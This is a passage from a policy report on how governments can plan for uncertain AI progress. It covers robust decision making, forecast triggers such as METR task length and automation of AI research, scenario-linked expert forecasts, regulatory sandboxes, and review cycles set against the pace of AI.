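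Suppose the Prepare scheme can take 10,000 people a month. The ministry doesn't know how many office workers will lose their jobs (from none to 500,000) or over how long (from 10 to 60 months). An analyst simulates thousands of combinations spread evenly across those ranges, and counts the scheme as failing if people lose their jobs faster than it can take them. It fails in about 32% of the runs.

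Software then looks for a simple description of the failures, such as "more than 250,000 job losses within 25 months". The scheme fails in every run that fits this description, and those runs make up 47% of all failures. The analyst can change the policy and search again. Doubling the scheme's capacity cuts the failures from 32% of runs to 9%, and the ministry can decide whether that is worth the cost.

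These percentages depend on the ranges the analyst chose, so they are not probabilities. They would have been higher if the analyst had allowed for up to a million job losses. The failure condition, more than 10,000 losses a month, depends on the model but not on the ranges, which is why the method is useful when experts can't agree on probabilities. Planners have used robust decision making mostly for water and climate, where they understand the physical system fairly well. Models of AI and the economy rest on weaker evidence, and a search through a model's inputs won't reveal an effect that the model leaves out.

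### Triggers

The search also gives the ministry a trigger to watch for, an observable event that people agree in advance will start a response or a review. For example, the ministry could start expanding the scheme if office job losses pass 8,000 a month.

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers based on AI progress. The first is met when AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, and the second when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either would mean officials should reconsider plans that assume transformative AI is a long way off.

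By METR's measure, AI could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time in February 2026. A two-week project takes about 80 working hours, which is 2.7 doublings more. AI would have reached 80 hours around October 2026 if the task length doubles every three months, or would reach it around September 2027 if the length doubles every seven. Even a measured figure of 80 hours might not show that the trigger has been met, because the trigger does not specify a success rate. The Government Office for Science also warns that METR's tasks are well-defined software problems and do not directly measure messier work.

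The share of AI research that AI has automated is much harder to establish. According to Sarma and colleagues, people still set the research strategy and came up with the new hypotheses in early 2026. METR's figures for Anthropic from autumn 2026 imply that AI had sped up the company's progress about 1.7 times. If automated work took no time and everything else took as long as before, AI had taken over 41% of the work (1 − 1/1.7). But METR's range for the acceleration from all causes was 1.3 to 3 times. If AI again caused 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's own speed-up was roughly 1.2 to 2.4 times, so its share of the work could be anywhere from under 20% to almost 60%, a range that includes the 50% threshold.

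AI companies could measure this better than outsiders because they know how many experiments AI agents run, how often the agents fail and which problems researchers hand over to them. But a company may not want to publish a number that could help its rivals or lead to new regulation. Sarma and colleagues suggest sharing the data through voluntary industry-wide commitments or agreements arranged by governments. They also want standard formats. Without them, one company could report the share of code that AI writes and another the share of experiments that AI designs, and the first could be 90% while the second was close to zero.

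People can also dispute whether a trigger has been met even when they agree on the facts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave such a restriction a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

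A government that had promised to review its policy after the first such restriction would have faced the same problem, because the wording excluded an event that most people would have thought relevant. The government could reduce this risk by naming someone to settle disputes and by using several indicators. For example, three indicators might each have a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real change, with independent errors.

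| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator is enough | 27% | 0.8% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 10.4% |

A review takes few resources, so one indicator could be enough to start it. New restrictions or large spending could require two. Real indicators often share errors, for example when they come from the same company's data, so the benefit of requiring two would be smaller than in the table.

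The right kind of trigger depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI does in tests, even before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Retraining can respond to observed job losses and wages if the government has built the retraining scheme beforehand. Sarma and colleagues would fund research and training in AI continuously, regardless of the forecasts.

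Sarma and colleagues conclude that indicators should structure regular assessment, not automatically trigger responses that governments committed to in advance, because the right response depends on the circumstances. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. But this history could also support advance commitments, since nobody had promised to act when AI passed those exams, which made it easy to do nothing. A duty to hold a review and publish the result within 60 days would force a decision without fixing in advance what that decision will be.

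### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed in 2020 that planners write several scenarios and attach clusters of precise forecasting questions to each. The answers arrive over months or years and show which scenario is beginning to match events. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* similarly recommends pairing AI scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

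The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to doing this for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Some questions cover the same topics as RAND's triggers. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is about AI's effects on AI research, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes forecasts of METR's task length.

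The panel also makes forecasts that depend on a scenario. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime in each scenario. The FBI's figure for reported losses in 2025 was nearly $21 billion.

| Year | Median forecast, slow progress | Median forecast, rapid progress |
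|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The FBI's next annual figure will therefore be weak evidence about which scenario is closer. Suppose officials consider only these two scenarios, give rapid progress a 25% chance, and then see 2026 losses above $31 billion. By the experts' median, losses that high had a 50% chance under rapid progress. If they had a 25% chance under slow progress, the odds of rapid progress double from 1:3 to 2:3, which raises its probability to 40%. Three independent results of this strength would together raise it from 25% to 73%. A single result shouldn't change a policy, partly because losses could rise for other reasons, such as victims reporting more crimes.

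Some forecasts attached to the scenarios are nearly impossible to check. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance under slow AI progress, and a 1% chance under rapid progress, that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. The difference matters to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, but there will be no series of outcomes to test the forecasters' calibration against. The panel's answers to questions about cybercrime can at least show whether it understands one way AI does harm.

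A ministry also needs to know how likely each scenario is, but the panel's results are easy to misread as probabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gave slow progress a 28% chance. The critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) quotes the survey question, which asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes later wording that matches that question, in which the average expert expects 28% of the panel to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress.

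An expert who is certain that progress will fall near the border between moderate and rapid might expect half the panel to choose each label. Another might see a 50% chance that everyone will choose rapid and a 50% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 50%, but only the second is uncertain about how fast progress will be. An official who entered 23% in a regret table as the probability of rapid progress would be treating the experts' answers as a probability they did not give.

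The panel's forecasts vary with the pace of AI but not with policy, so even correct probabilities would not show the effect of the minister's decisions. To decide whether to fund better protection against fraud, for example, the minister needs two estimates of losses under rapid progress, one with the protection and one without.

### From scans to scenarios to sandboxes

In principle, one instrument's results can set the next one's questions. Horizon scanners find an early sign of change, scenario writers work out what would make it important, and a sandbox tests the part that depends on how people use a product.

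Policy Horizons Canada has documented the first half of this route, in which it turned its earlier insights about AI into four scenarios. There is no documented case of the second half for AI. Firms apply to sandboxes with products they already want to sell, so regulators mostly test what firms bring them. Some experts surveyed in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) wanted the EU's AI Office to have a stronger mandate for foresight and horizon scanning. The same office may now run a sandbox, so it could in future connect foresight and sandbox testing.

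A sandbox could test questions raised by the British scenarios. In Transformation Economy, people still approve the important decisions but override AI less and less, while in Augmented Growth they stay involved in most tasks. A regulator could require every workplace trial to record how often staff override the AI in the first and sixth months. The British trial of AI for chest X-rays tracked a similar measure, how often readers agreed with the AI. Nobody appears to have designed that trial with a scenario in mind, but results like these from several professions would help officials judge which scenario is more realistic.

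### What officials have done with the results

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its AI scenarios to stress-test policies, but it does not name a policy that any department changed as a result. It also reports that the scenarios are in regular demand. Thirteen departments and agencies joined workshops for the 2026 set.

Its most detailed example is the health department's project. Officials adapted the scenarios to health and social care, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to find out whether the scenarios were credible and what risks each one involved. The published account explains the method but doesn't identify a decision that resulted from it. The project may well have influenced decisions in private, since ministers rarely say which workshops influenced them. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets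 out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) likewise describes what the office asks departments to do, but this doesn't show that they do it.

Other reports of uptake are similar. The OECD worked with Bengio and colleagues to include its scenarios in their international report, which brought them to more governments. Balzer writes that the Horizon Summit's findings on AI regulation in India reached officials and companies at an event before the country's 2026 AI summit and led to a long-term study group. Balzer works with the method himself, so his account is not independent, and forming a study group falls well short of adopting a new rule.

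Sarma and colleagues argue that officials underuse forecasts partly because a forecast rarely shows how a decision would change the outcome. They think senior officials will probably need to direct the integration of forecasts into planning, because it rarely happens by itself. Balzer blames short-term politics and crises for pushing long-term work aside. The two explanations call for different remedies. Better forecasting questions would help an official who wants to use a forecast, but would do little for one whose minister has to deal with a crisis that week.

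In 2024, Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts about how to keep AI law effective as the technology changes. The experts were policymakers, academics, and people from think tanks and industry. In the second of two rounds, experts rated six ways to keep the EU's AI Act flexible and lasting, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

| Way to keep the law up to date | Total score (18 experts) | Average |
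|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 80 | 4.4 |
| Amending the rules through delegated and implementing acts | 71 | 3.9 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 65 | 3.6 |
| A risk-based approach | 65 | 3.6 |
| Standards developed with industry | 64 | 3.6 |
| National sandboxes and test-beds | 61 | 3.4 |

Delegated and implementing acts let the European Commission change details without a new law. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that lasting regulation depends more on whether authorities have the money and commitment to enforce and update it than on how legislators draft it.

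Enforcement leads by a wide margin, but the order of the last four means little. If two of the 18 experts had rated sandboxes 5 instead of 2, sandboxes would have come third. The second round included only one person from industry and took place before any AI Act sandbox had begun work, so the experts could judge only the idea. Their ratings are also opinions about what makes law last, and testing them would require comparing laws that became outdated with laws that did not.

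Enforcement and sandboxes also need the same specialists. An authority with too few to investigate companies will struggle to supervise trials, and any it assigns to a sandbox are unavailable for investigations. The survey is therefore more useful for deciding where a small authority should assign its first few specialists than for deciding whether it should have a sandbox.

### Policy cycles and the pace of AI

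In the first round of the same survey, 81% of the experts thought AI was likely or very likely to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the AI Act took over three years to pass. The British office took 31 months to replace its first AI scenarios.

The table shows how much the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow over such periods. The seven-month doubling time is METR's estimate from 2025, and the three-month doubling time roughly matches its figures from March 2024 to February 2026.

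| Period | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the AI Act (3 years) | 35-fold | 4,100-fold |
| Between the two British sets (31 months) | 22-fold | 1,300-fold |
| One year | 3.3-fold | 16-fold |
| Three months | 1.3-fold | 2-fold |

Some rules become outdated faster than others. A ban on discrimination in hiring applies to whatever software an employer uses. One expert surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues argued that regulation sets the values that new technologies have to respect, so it need not keep up with each new product. The problem is most serious for rules and plans that depend on what AI can do, such as a threshold for testing models or an assumption about which jobs are safe.

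Governments can review their plans on fixed dates or when a trigger occurs. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. With annual reviews, six months pass on average before anyone formally considers an important change. Quarterly reviews reduce that delay to six weeks, and a good trigger could reduce it to days.

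But a trigger works only for changes that somebody anticipated, and it fails if its indicator stops working, as happened when AI models became too capable for the AI Security Institute's hacking test. A fixed date works even when nobody has noticed a change, and it is harder to block for an official who dislikes the likely conclusion.

Scheduled reviews can also run late. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast update for the second quarter of 2026 in August because other projects had delayed it. Their timelines had changed little. When reviews are frequent, most will probably find little change, and officials may stop taking them seriously. Frequent updates can also make policy unstable if each new forecast leads to a new plan.

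A reasonable compromise is to update the evidence every quarter, review the policy once a year, and hold an extra review whenever a trigger occurs. How much more frequent reviews help depends on how quickly the government can act afterwards. Suppose large job losses begin, and the ministry then needs a year to pass a retraining law and 18 months to build the scheme. Help would arrive after 36 months on average with annual reviews, and after 31.5 months with quarterly ones. If the ministry had chosen Prepare and could expand its scheme within three months, the averages would be nine months and four and a half months.
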